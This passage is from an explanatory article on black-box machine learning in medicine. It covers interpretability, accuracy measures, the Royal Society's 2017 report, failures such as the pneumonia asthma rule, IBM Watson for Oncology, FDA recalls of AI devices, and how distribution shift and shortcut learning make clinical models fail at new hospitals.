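# Black-box machine learning in medicine: failures, generalisation and clinicians' demand for explanation

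## What a black-box model is, and what the Royal Society said in 2017

A black-box model is a computer model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. In medicine the input is usually a patient's data, such as a scan, blood results or a health record, and the output is a diagnosis, a risk score or a suggested treatment. Most of these models come from machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Since the mid-2010s developers have built models that match specialists at reading some kinds of medical image, yet clinicians and regulators have been slow to rely on them. Their reluctance comes from two questions that people easily confuse, whether a model works for the patients it is used on and whether anyone can explain its answer. These are separate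 questions because a model can be accurate even if nobody can explain it, and a model that people can follow may still be wrong.

### How a model learns from patients

Specialists diagnose diabetic eye disease by looking for bleeding or leaking fluid in photographs of the back of the eye. Researchers at Google assembled 128,000 of these photographs that human experts had already graded. The experts' grade is the "label", and training brings the model's output close to it. The model starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, at more or less arbitrary values. It combines these weights with the pixel values of one photograph to produce a score. The training software compares the score with the label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with each photograph and goes through the whole collection many times.

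When the scores are close enough to the grades, developers usually freeze the weights, check the model on labelled photographs held back from training, and use it on new patients, whose photographs nobody has graded yet. Google's model was about as accurate as ophthalmologists, according to *Machine learning* (2017), a report by the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences.

Google's model is a neural network, and its weights are the strengths of connections between many small computing units arranged in layers. The bottom layer takes in the pixels, each layer above responds to patterns of activity in the layer beneath, and the top layer produces the decision. Each weight plays a small part in the score of every photograph, and its contribution depends on all the others. No single weight stands for "bleeding" or "fluid", so a doctor could not get a reason from a printout of the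 weights, even though its millions of numbers would describe the model completely.

A short decision tree, by contrast, is an interpretable model, which means it is simple enough in form for a person to read how each input changes the output. An invented tree for chest infections might have two questions: whether the patient is over 65 and, if so, whether their breathing rate is above 30 breaths a minute. A patient who meets both conditions is classed as high risk. A doctor can trace a patient's path through those questions and object to a particular step.

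People can still misinterpret a readable model, though. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish and Hall, 2020), a study for the PHG Foundation, a health policy charity in Cambridge, borrows an example from the machine-learning writer Christoph Molnar. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. One that prices houses from their floor area and number of rooms may give rooms a negative weight, because floor area already provides most of the information and buyers in that market like big rooms. Someone who looked only at that weight would conclude that extra rooms make houses cheaper. A medical risk model that included both body weight and body mass index could mislead a doctor in the same way.

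The Royal Society also pointed out that a decision tree may need many thousands of rules to predict accurately, and nobody can read a tree that large. But Ordish and Hall warn against using complexity to measure how hard a model is to understand, because one person may understand a model that another person with the same information does not. They also mention experiments in which users agreed that decision trees and tables of rules were comprehensible, but these recorded users' impressions and did not test their understanding.

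A model may also be a black box because its owner keeps it secret, even if its form is simple. Ordish and Hall take from the sociologist Jenna Burrell a distinction between opacity that comes from the nature of machine learning and opacity that comes from corporate or state secrecy. If a company sells hospitals a ten-line decision tree but keeps the ten lines as a trade secret, the tree is a black box to the doctors who use it, although they could read it in a minute if they were allowed to see it. If a university instead publishes every weight of a neural network along with its training data, doctors can inspect everything and still be unable to follow it. A contract, a court or a regulator can end secrecy by forcing disclosure, but disclosure alone doesn't make a complex model easier to understand.

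The legal scholar Nicholson Price, whose definition of black-box medicine Ordish and Hall adopt, includes cases where the relationship an algorithm finds is explicit, but the underlying biology is too complex for science to understand or for a clinical trial to test. Reading such a model shows a doctor which inputs changed the score, but not why those inputs are associated with the disease. The reason matters when the doctor wants to intervene, because machine learning finds correlations and a treatment has to act on causes.

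### Measuring whether a model works

Researchers test separately whether a model's answers are right, by comparing its scores with what turned out to be true of the patients. In the invented results below, a model has scored 100 patients, 10 of whom have the condition, and the hospital raises an alert for anyone who scores 30% or more.

| Risk the model gives | Patients | Have the condition | Do not have it |
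|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (alert) | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| 2% | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 76 of 90, or 84%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 6 of 20, or 30%. All three depend on the threshold the hospital sets for an alert. If the hospital lowered it to 10%, the model would flag 9 of the 10 patients with the condition, but false alerts would rise from 14 to 41 and the positive predictive value would fall to 18%.

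AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not use the line. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The table contains 900 such pairs (10 × 90). The patient with the condition has the higher score in 603 of them and ties in 214, so the AUROC is (603 + 107) / 900, or 0.79.

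Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. The invented model is perfectly calibrated. Of the 30 patients it gave a 10% risk, for example, 3 have the condition. If a software fault doubled every score, the order of the patients would stay the same and the AUROC would still be 0.79, but patients given a 60% risk would really have a 30% risk. A model can therefore have a good AUROC and still produce risk figures that would badly mislead a doctor.

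Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. In a clinic where 1 patient in 100 has the condition, the same model's positive predictive value falls to about 4%, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Roughly one alert in every 27 would be correct.

### The Royal Society's report of April 2017

The Royal Society started its machine learning project in November 2015, looking five to ten years ahead, and the statistician Peter Donnelly chaired the group that wrote the report (World Economic Forum, 2017). The group was hopeful about medicine, one of many fields it considered, along with transport, finance, policing and education. Besides the Google eye model, it described a breast cancer system that judged tissue samples more accurately than pathologists did, partly by using image features that pathologists had never used.

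In a short passage relevant to black boxes, the Royal Society wrote that when a decision has a significant impact on a person or on society, "demonstrably higher accuracy than alternative techniques may not be enough" to create confidence in a system, and it becomes more important to understand how the system arrived at its answer. The group offered this as a judgement and cited no study of doctors. The statement applies to lending as much as to medicine.

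It then gave three reasons for wanting systems that people can interpret. One was that people who can see how an algorithm works can predict its behaviour in untested situations. People have a fair sense of what a colleague will do in an unfamiliar case. The group found it understandable that they are warier of an algorithm, which may analyse the case quite differently and may lack the "judgement brakes" of a human decision.

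Interpretability also helps developers find a model's weaknesses. The group gave the example of a model that placed pneumonia patients with asthma in a lower risk category than clinicians would have expected. The last reason was fairness, since society may hold that people deserve to know why an important decision went against them. The group thought the European Union's new data protection law also implied this principle.

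Two of these reasons, predicting a model's behaviour and finding its weaknesses, are means to a safer model. Better testing might in principle achieve the same thing, and whether explanation or testing does so more effectively is an empirical question. Owing someone an explanation is a separate reason, because a patient turned down for a transplant could reasonably want to know the grounds even if the decision was right by every measure in the table above.

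Developers usually train a model on part of their data and test it on the part they held back. The Royal Society warned, however, that in use the model may be given cases far outside the range of the held-back data, and the test result may not hold for them. It advised drawing both parts from as wide a range of data as possible and matching them closely to real conditions. It also stressed the need to predict how a model will behave in untested situations, because no set of held-back patients covers everyone a hospital will see.

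The other limit concerns systems that keep learning after release. Their behaviour changes as they run, and the data they receive may change too, so it is hard to guarantee anything from a test done beforehand. In 2017 this was the less pressing of the two limits, because developers froze most models before release so that people could check them.

The group thought two lines of research offered some help with both limits. Developers could train a model for the worst data it might conceivably receive, at the risk of poor performance in ordinary conditions. Or they could build a system that compares its surroundings with its training conditions and raises an alarm, or switches to a more cautious method, when the two no longer match.

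The Royal Society was fairly guarded about how to make models interpretable. It said that publishing a program's code would not be enough, because the code shows how a model learns, not which features of the data it ends up relying on. Restricting developers to readable methods such as decision trees might make models less accurate. A more promising idea was to split the task into stages whose intermediate results a person can inspect. For eye disease, one model might mark bleeding and fluid on the photograph and another might grade the disease from those marks, which a doctor could check. The Society doubted that every task could be divided this way.

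The remaining approach is to leave the accurate black box alone and train a second system to explain it. This produces a post-hoc explanation, an account that a separate method generates after the fact and that may or may not match what the model did. The Royal Society saw promising work in this direction but warned that, because the second system only approximates the first, it may fail to explain the first system's behaviour or may "lead to false confidence in some important settings". For example, the second system can match the model on nearly all patients but differ from it on rare ones, and a doctor who reads a sensible explanation cannot tell whether the patient is one of those exceptions.

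The group also compared machine learning with human decision-making. It observed that human decisions draw on expertise and experience, but that the process "can itself be somewhat opaque" and prone to bias. A doctor may diagnose correctly without being able to explain fully how. The Royal Society therefore concluded that the key consideration may be how much a system improves on existing practice, and that the answer will vary from one use to another. The group left open who should choose between accuracy and transparency when a developer cannot have both. It recommended against a single set of rules for all machine learning, preferring that each sector deal with its own cases.

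### Whom the Royal Society asked

The report's original research surveyed the public, not clinicians, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of what doctors think. Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) describes the survey, which interviewed 978 people aged 15 and over at home in January and February 2016. Only 9% had heard of "machine learning", and 3% felt they knew at least a fair amount about it. Far more knew of particular uses: 89% had heard of at least one of eight examples, and 47% had heard of computers that analyse medical records to help diagnose patients. Because so few people were familiar with machine learning, their opinions of that medical use were first reactions: 40% thought the benefits bigger than the risks, 30% thought the opposite and 23% thought them equal.

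The dialogue events explored people's views in more depth, but with far fewer participants. Ipsos MORI held weekend workshops in London and Birmingham and evening groups in Oxford and Huddersfield, with 73 participants in total, and treats the results as illustrations of how people reason, not as statistics. Participants saw the most promise in health. The breast cancer example, in which pathologists had used three features of the tissue and the model measured 6,642, persuaded many of them that machine learning could work at all.

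The participants' one firm condition was that a human doctor must review and decide the final diagnosis and treatment, and tell the patient. Most were sceptical about using machines in mental health, because they doubted a machine could take in enough of a person's circumstances. One Birmingham participant, who had seen three or four psychologists before getting a diagnosis, disagreed and thought a computer would have been quicker.

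Most participants were relaxed about black boxes. They had little interest in how the algorithms worked, and assumed that experts understood them and that nobody would keep using one that failed. One said, "I don't know how to fly an aeroplane, but I trust the pilot." They asked for thorough testing, evidence of safety and a person in charge. Some did want explanations, but for loan decisions. The Oxford group wanted to hear which criteria a mortgage applicant had failed to meet, and a group in Birmingham feared that if no human could follow a decision, a glitch might go on harming people unnoticed. The Birmingham group's worry also applies to hospitals. However, these were lay people thinking about their own treatment and finances, whereas a clinician has to act on a model's output and answer for the result.

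Two years later, on 29 March 2019, the Royal Society and the UK's Academy of Medical Sciences held a workshop for researchers and clinicians. *AI in health and care* (2019) is their summary of the discussion. One question was how clinicians can have confidence in the algorithms they deal with. The summary repeats the point that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, can be highly accurate even though its results are hard to explain.

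It gives at least as much space to whether those results hold up. It says clinicians will need to be confident that a system designed in one area will work in another, and its example is a system for running a hospital, not for diagnosis. But it says detailed technical explanations "might not be helpful for all users". Participants also considered a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers had built it from 17,000 American cases and checked it against 79,000 further records, but nobody had yet tried it in a clinic, and its advice might not transfer to hospitals elsewhere.

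The Royal Society and Academy of Medical Sciences present the document as a note of discussions that does not necessarily reflect every participant's view. It does not record how many clinicians shared each concern, so it can show that some had these worries in 2019 but not how common the worries were.

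## Reported cases of dangerous errors

The pneumonia model that the Royal Society mentioned comes from a mid-1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, and treating it cost over $3 billion. The project's doctors and computer scientists wanted to predict each patient's risk of death, to help doctors decide whom to admit and who could safely stay at home.

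### The pneumonia data and the asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. Each record listed 46 findings from the start of the stay, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died in hospital. The team chose 9,847 patients at random for training and tested the models on the other 4,352.

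Cooper and colleagues looked mainly at deaths among the patients whom each model had predicted to survive, because a doctor might send home a patient rated low-risk. Among the roughly 30% of patients whom a model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. One of the eight was a neural network with about 600 weights. The researchers considered it a weakness that the network was a black box, partly because people could not easily add medical knowledge that the data lacked.

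Another method produced "if … then" rules that a doctor can read. One rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) tuned the method by counting a death in the low-risk group as a much worse mistake than an unnecessary admission. The project's clinicians thought a death rate of about 1% in that group was acceptable. With a penalty of 30 to 1, the rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of them died.

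On one of the project's datasets, this method also produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that lowered their risk.

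The two papers from the 1990s do not report this rule and mention asthma only as one of the inputs. The story comes from the 2015 paper, whose first author, Rich Caruana, had worked on the original project. Caruana and colleagues also fitted a new model to the same 14,199 patients and found the asthma pattern again, so the story does not rest only on memory. They do not report how many patients with asthma went to intensive care or how many died.

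Testing the model on held-back patients would not have exposed the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of the test patients had asthma and that 10 of them died after intensive care. A model that gives each of them a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated for this group. If 40 of the 200 would have died at home, the data could not show it, because every patient had been in hospital. A test at another hospital would also miss the error if doctors there sent asthma patients to intensive care too. The error is an example of a catastrophic failure, one that could kill or seriously harm patients and that good average accuracy conceals.

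Cooper and colleagues knew that their data had this gap. They wrote that using the models required assuming that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. That assumption fails for asthma patients. The team thought it would be unethical to assign patients to home or hospital at random, but suggested a trial that would give the model to some clinicians and not others, then compare their patients' outcomes. Such a trial might have revealed the asthma problem, but only after doctors had begun acting on the scores. Researchers found it earlier by reading the rules, before anyone used a model on a patient.

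### Why the team rejected the neural network

Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset a network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted findings. On the 14,199 patients the network's lead was only about 0.02, closer to the small differences Cooper and colleagues found. Choosing a readable model therefore meant losing much more accuracy on the first dataset than on the second.

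The team assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that, for example by retraining it without asthma patients or by removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else might need fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

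Developers can check a black box for an error they already suspect. They could have entered the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and compared the scores. Errors that nobody has thought of are much harder to find, and a list of rules has an advantage there because people can read it. But someone still has to notice that a rule is wrong. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew, and a false rule that sounded medically sensible could have been missed.

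### What a readable model scored

Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues tried a more flexible kind of readable model on the same patients. A generalised additive model gives each finding its own curve and adds up the results. Their version also includes some pairs of findings:

log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, and a baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. Each f is a graph that a doctor can look at. For an 86-year-old, the age graph adds about 0.35 to the log-odds, which by itself raises a 10% risk to about 14%. The pneumonia model had 56 such terms, one for each of the 46 findings and 10 for pairs of findings.

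The researchers compared it with logistic regression and with two opaque methods, random forests and LogitBoost, which combine many decision trees. They also ran all the methods on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving.

| Model | Can people read it? | AUROC, pneumonia deaths | AUROC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
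| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs had the best score for pneumonia and practically tied with LogitBoost on the second task. The comparison did not include a new neural network, and both tasks used tables of patient findings, not images. The model was also harder to read on the second task, where it had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

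Caruana and colleagues found the asthma term in the pneumonia model at once, and could set it to zero or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which looked suspicious and which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but said that this needed further investigation. The heart-rate graph had a flat stretch that contained no patients, because the database recorded any rate from 40 to 120 as zero, the same value it used for a missing measurement.

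In a talk two years later, Caruana (2017) concluded that even a model with an AUROC of 0.95 is unsafe to use on patients unless an expert can understand and edit it. The pneumonia case supports the narrower conclusion that a high score on data from past care cannot show what will happen when the model changes that care. Reading the model is one way to find the problem, but data on patients treated at home, which Cooper and colleagues planned to use next, could also have revealed it.

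### IBM's Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. The pneumonia team found its error before using the model, but IBM was already promoting Watson to hospitals worldwide when its own specialists and customers reported dangerous advice. The health news site STAT broke the story in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), and the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, lists the article. STAT had obtained slides that Andrew Norden, the deputy health chief of IBM's Watson business, presented in June and July 2017. Gizmodo quoted a passage from the slides describing the software's advice as "often inaccurate".

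In one example, IBM Watson recommended a drug that can cause severe or fatal haemorrhage to treat a man who was already bleeding badly, according to Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018). A doctor could reject that advice without knowing how Watson worked, because the drug is plainly dangerous for a patient in that condition. The danger is not plain in the same way when a model gives a patient with asthma a low pneumonia risk score.

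According to the slides, the problem arose because IBM engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, had trained Watson on a few hypothetical cases and the recommendations of a few specialists (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*). Hypothetical patients have no real outcomes, so software trained on them can at best reproduce what those specialists would prescribe. IBM nevertheless said that the recommendations were based on data from real patients (Advisory Board, *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals*, 2018).

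Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed. IBM disputed the account, calling it "not an accurate or timely representation", and said that 230 hospitals were using its cancer and genomics products. Nextgov reported that the software had helped treat more than 84,000 patients. These figures don't give an error rate, because "multiple examples" of unsafe advice could mean a handful or hundreds. The case is good evidence that IBM's own experts considered some of the advice dangerous, but not that the advice injured anyone.

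### Recalls of AI devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared against the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once. Those 60 accounted for 182 recall events, but a recall that covered several devices counted once for each. Recalls include corrections, such as software fixes, as well as withdrawals.

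Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 recall events. Another 44 involved delays or loss of function, and most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards. Seventy-nine (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices that reached the market by the same route. This comparison measures how early recalls came, not how likely AI devices are to be recalled.

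Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied a similar list of 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 (4.8%) had been recalled. They also searched the FDA's database of adverse-event reports and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Of the 826 devices that appeared in neither source, 22 had been recalled, compared with 8 of the 16 that appeared in both.

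Both groups asked whether poorly tested devices were recalled more often. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance. In Ren and colleagues' data, recalls affected 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. The gap was smaller in their statistical model, which gave a typical device with no reported problems a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The ranges of uncertainty largely overlapped (1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%). The model also adjusted for the kinds of problem reported, which may have hidden part of the effect if weak testing leads to those problems.

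Many of these recalls may have had little to do with machine learning. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of products combining software with hardware were recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software products. Twelve of the recalled devices had problems with how people used them, and 11 had problems with the software itself. Neither research group sorted devices by whether anyone could explain their output, so the recall figures cannot show whether black-box models fail more often than readable ones.

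### Injuries reported in sinus surgery

In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of AI in operating rooms, which Tuoi Tre News republished in full as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Its main case was the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the device. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest safe path between two points.

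The device had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The agency has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. They describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most of these cases the system allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain, another had a puncture at the base of the skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

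This is roughly a ninefold rise in reports per year, but Reuters does not give the number of operations in either period. If surgeons used the device far more after 2021, reports would have risen even with no increase in the risk per operation. TruDi was already a navigation system before it had any AI, so an error in an instrument's position could come from a part that does not use machine learning.

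Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One alleges that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. According to the lawsuits, both operations were performed by the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, which makes it even harder to tell whether the device or the surgeon's use of it was at fault. Acclarent denies the claims. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects its AI to any injury.

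Reuters also counted 1,401 FDA reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the agency's list of 1,357 AI devices. Only 115 of them, about 8%, mention software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 of the 1,401 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one event. It attributed some of the others to user confusion or to the way the data appeared on screen, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

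### From single cases to rates

The asthma rule is a single case, but it is well documented and enough to show that a model with a good test score can be unsafe. Estimating how often such errors happen requires a count of how many times doctors used a model, which the FDA's records don't contain. The agency also warns that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that nobody can assign blame from the reports alone.

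The records probably also miss many errors. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that radiology accounts for 78% of the FDA's cleared AI devices. If a model overlooks a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later, and the hospital may treat this as a late diagnosis without suspecting the software. A device that gives a surgeon the wrong position during an operation is much more likely to prompt a report.

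To show that a model caused harm, researchers also need to know what would have happened without it. Surgeons injured patients in sinus operations before TruDi had AI, and oncologists working unaided sometimes choose the wrong drug. The trial that Cooper and colleagues proposed would have provided that comparison, but according to the radiology paper's title, only three of the 1,357 devices have been tested for their effect on patient outcomes.

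## Why a model that works in one hospital can fail in the next

The asthma rule described past care accurately but would have become dangerous if hospitals had changed their care to follow it. A model can also go wrong because another hospital starts using it. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call it a major cause of malfunction in clinical AI.

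### Three kinds of distribution shift

A model learns how findings x, such as the pixels of an X-ray, relate to a disease y. A new hospital can differ in how common each set of findings is, P(x), how common the disease is, P(y), or how likely a patient with given findings is to have the disease, P(y|x).

Different patients or equipment change P(x). Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, imagine a model that learns to outline brain tumours from research scans, mostly of older patients in a powerful 3-tesla scanner. A hospital then uses it on patients of all ages with an ordinary 1.5-tesla machine. If only the ages differ, and a given scan still means the same thing, the model should remain valid for the kinds of patient it was trained on, but there is no guarantee it will work for others. A new scanner causes more trouble because the same brain produces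 different pixels. A change of software can have the same effect. In their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson and colleagues cite a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when the hospital replaced its data software with a system that recorded identical measurements slightly differently.

The disease rate, P(y), can differ between hospitals. A cancer centre sees more tumours than a community hospital, even if tumours look the same in both places.

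In the remaining case, the relation between findings and disease changes. Finlayson and colleagues give statins, which lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, as one example. Suppose that, before statins were common, 20 of every 100 patients with a certain age, blood pressure and cholesterol level later had a heart attack, and that the drugs now prevent five of those attacks. The model still gives these patients a 20% risk when the true figure is 15%. New tests can also change the relation. Older blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were positive almost only after a heart attack, while newer, more sensitive tests are also positive in several other conditions. Covid-19 changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020.

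Sometimes only the definition of the disease changes. When the American government introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, according to work that Finlayson and colleagues cite, and recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. A model trained on the old records would have been predicting sepsis under a definition that hospitals no longer used. Developers can correct for a change in the disease rate if they know the new rate, but Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for a changed definition except relabelling some of the data.

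### The same model at two disease rates

Suppose two hospitals each use a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients. The disease affects 20% of the patients in one hospital and 2% in the other.

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 160 | 16 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 980 |
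| False alerts (10% of them) | 80 | 98 |
| All alerts | 240 | 114 |
| Positive predictive value | 160 / 240 = 67% | 16 / 114 = 14% |

The same model ranks patients equally well in both hospitals, so its AUROC is the same. But two in three of its alerts are right in the first hospital, compared with one in seven in the second.

The risk figures that the model prints are wrong in the second hospital too, and a short formula corrects them. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, give a version of it that is equivalent to this one:

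new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new hospital / odds of disease in the old one)

A risk of 67% is odds of 2 to 1. The odds of disease are 0.25 in the first hospital (20 to 80) and about 0.0204 in the second (2 to 98). The new odds are 2 × 0.0204 / 0.25, or 0.163, which is a risk of 14%.

This correction works only if the disease looks the same in both places. If the first hospital is a referral centre whose patients arrive with advanced disease, the second may have milder cases that the model misses more often. Sensitivity then falls as well, and adjusting for the disease rate will not restore it.

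### How a model learns a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no reliable link to the disease. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) attribute many apparently unrelated failures of neural networks to shortcuts. In one of their examples, a model built to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the image.

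An invented example shows how well a model can score by recognising only which hospital an image came from. Developers pool 1,000 X-rays from hospital A, where 300 patients have pneumonia, with 1,000 from hospital B, where 20 do. The model has learned nothing about lungs, and gives every image from A a score of 30% and every image from B 2%. Calculating the AUROC involves pairing each of the 320 patients who have pneumonia with each of the 1,680 who do not, which makes 537,600 pairs.

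| Patient with pneumonia | Patient without pneumonia | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | From B | 300 × 980 = 294,000 | Correct |
| From A | From A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | Tie |
| From B | From B | 20 × 980 = 19,600 | Tie |
| From B | From A | 20 × 700 = 14,000 | Wrong |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (294,000 + 114,800) / 537,600, or 0.76. Within either hospital, every patient has the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance.

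Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this calculation with real X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. Some of the gap between the two rates may come from labelling, since the Mount Sinai labels included cases where a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A model can use the gap to improve its score whether it comes from labelling or disease. A network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals.

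Most models combine a shortcut with some genuine skill. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a breast cancer model on American and British images. Cancer appeared in 0.9% of the American screening examinations but 31.4% of the British ones, because the British collection had been enriched with cancers. The model's AUROC was 0.945 on the pooled test set, 0.838 on the American part and 0.892 on the British part. The pooled score was higher than either separate score because recognising which country an image came from also helped the model predict cancer. When the researchers drew cancers and healthy cases equally from both sources during training, the pooled score fell to 0.920, but the American score rose to 0.861 and the British score to 0.918.

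Training favours such features because it selects for anything that reduces error. In the pooled X-rays, an image from hospital A is 15 times as likely to show pneumonia, so a model that ignored the hospital would estimate risk less accurately. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) makes the related point that even a "perfect" model that made no errors on a dataset would reproduce its bias. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual training methods lean towards simple rules and do little to make a network keep learning once a simple rule works. Collecting more data rarely helps, because a larger collection usually contains the same misleading patterns.

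The hospital is only one possible shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) also lists signs of treatment, notes on the image, and a patient's age, sex or race where the disease rate varies between groups. Signs of treatment are particularly dangerous. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A model that relies on drains will find patients who have already been treated and miss those who still need treatment.

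Kina and Petersen tested a network trained on X-rays in which three-quarters of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and three-quarters of the other patients did not. Its AUROC was 0.995 on collapsed lungs with drains and healthy lungs without them. On collapsed lungs without drains and healthy lungs with them, it was 0.23, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The two test sets together held only 100 images, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

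The researchers then recalibrated the scores separately for patients with and without drains, weighting the cases so that a collapsed lung counted as equally common in both groups. The AUROC became 0.73 on both sets, so the network must have learned something about the lung itself that its reliance on the drain had obscured. This correction works only for a shortcut that someone has already identified, and it requires data on whether each new patient has a drain. Classifiers built on large, ready-made medical image models, now a common starting point for developers, still relied on the drain.

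### When the model follows the doctors

Hospital records show what doctors did as well as what was wrong with the patient. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a lactate test, takes blood cultures and perhaps starts antibiotics, and each of these actions enters the record before anyone confirms the diagnosis. A model that uses these entries can predict sepsis very well by detecting that a doctor already suspects it.

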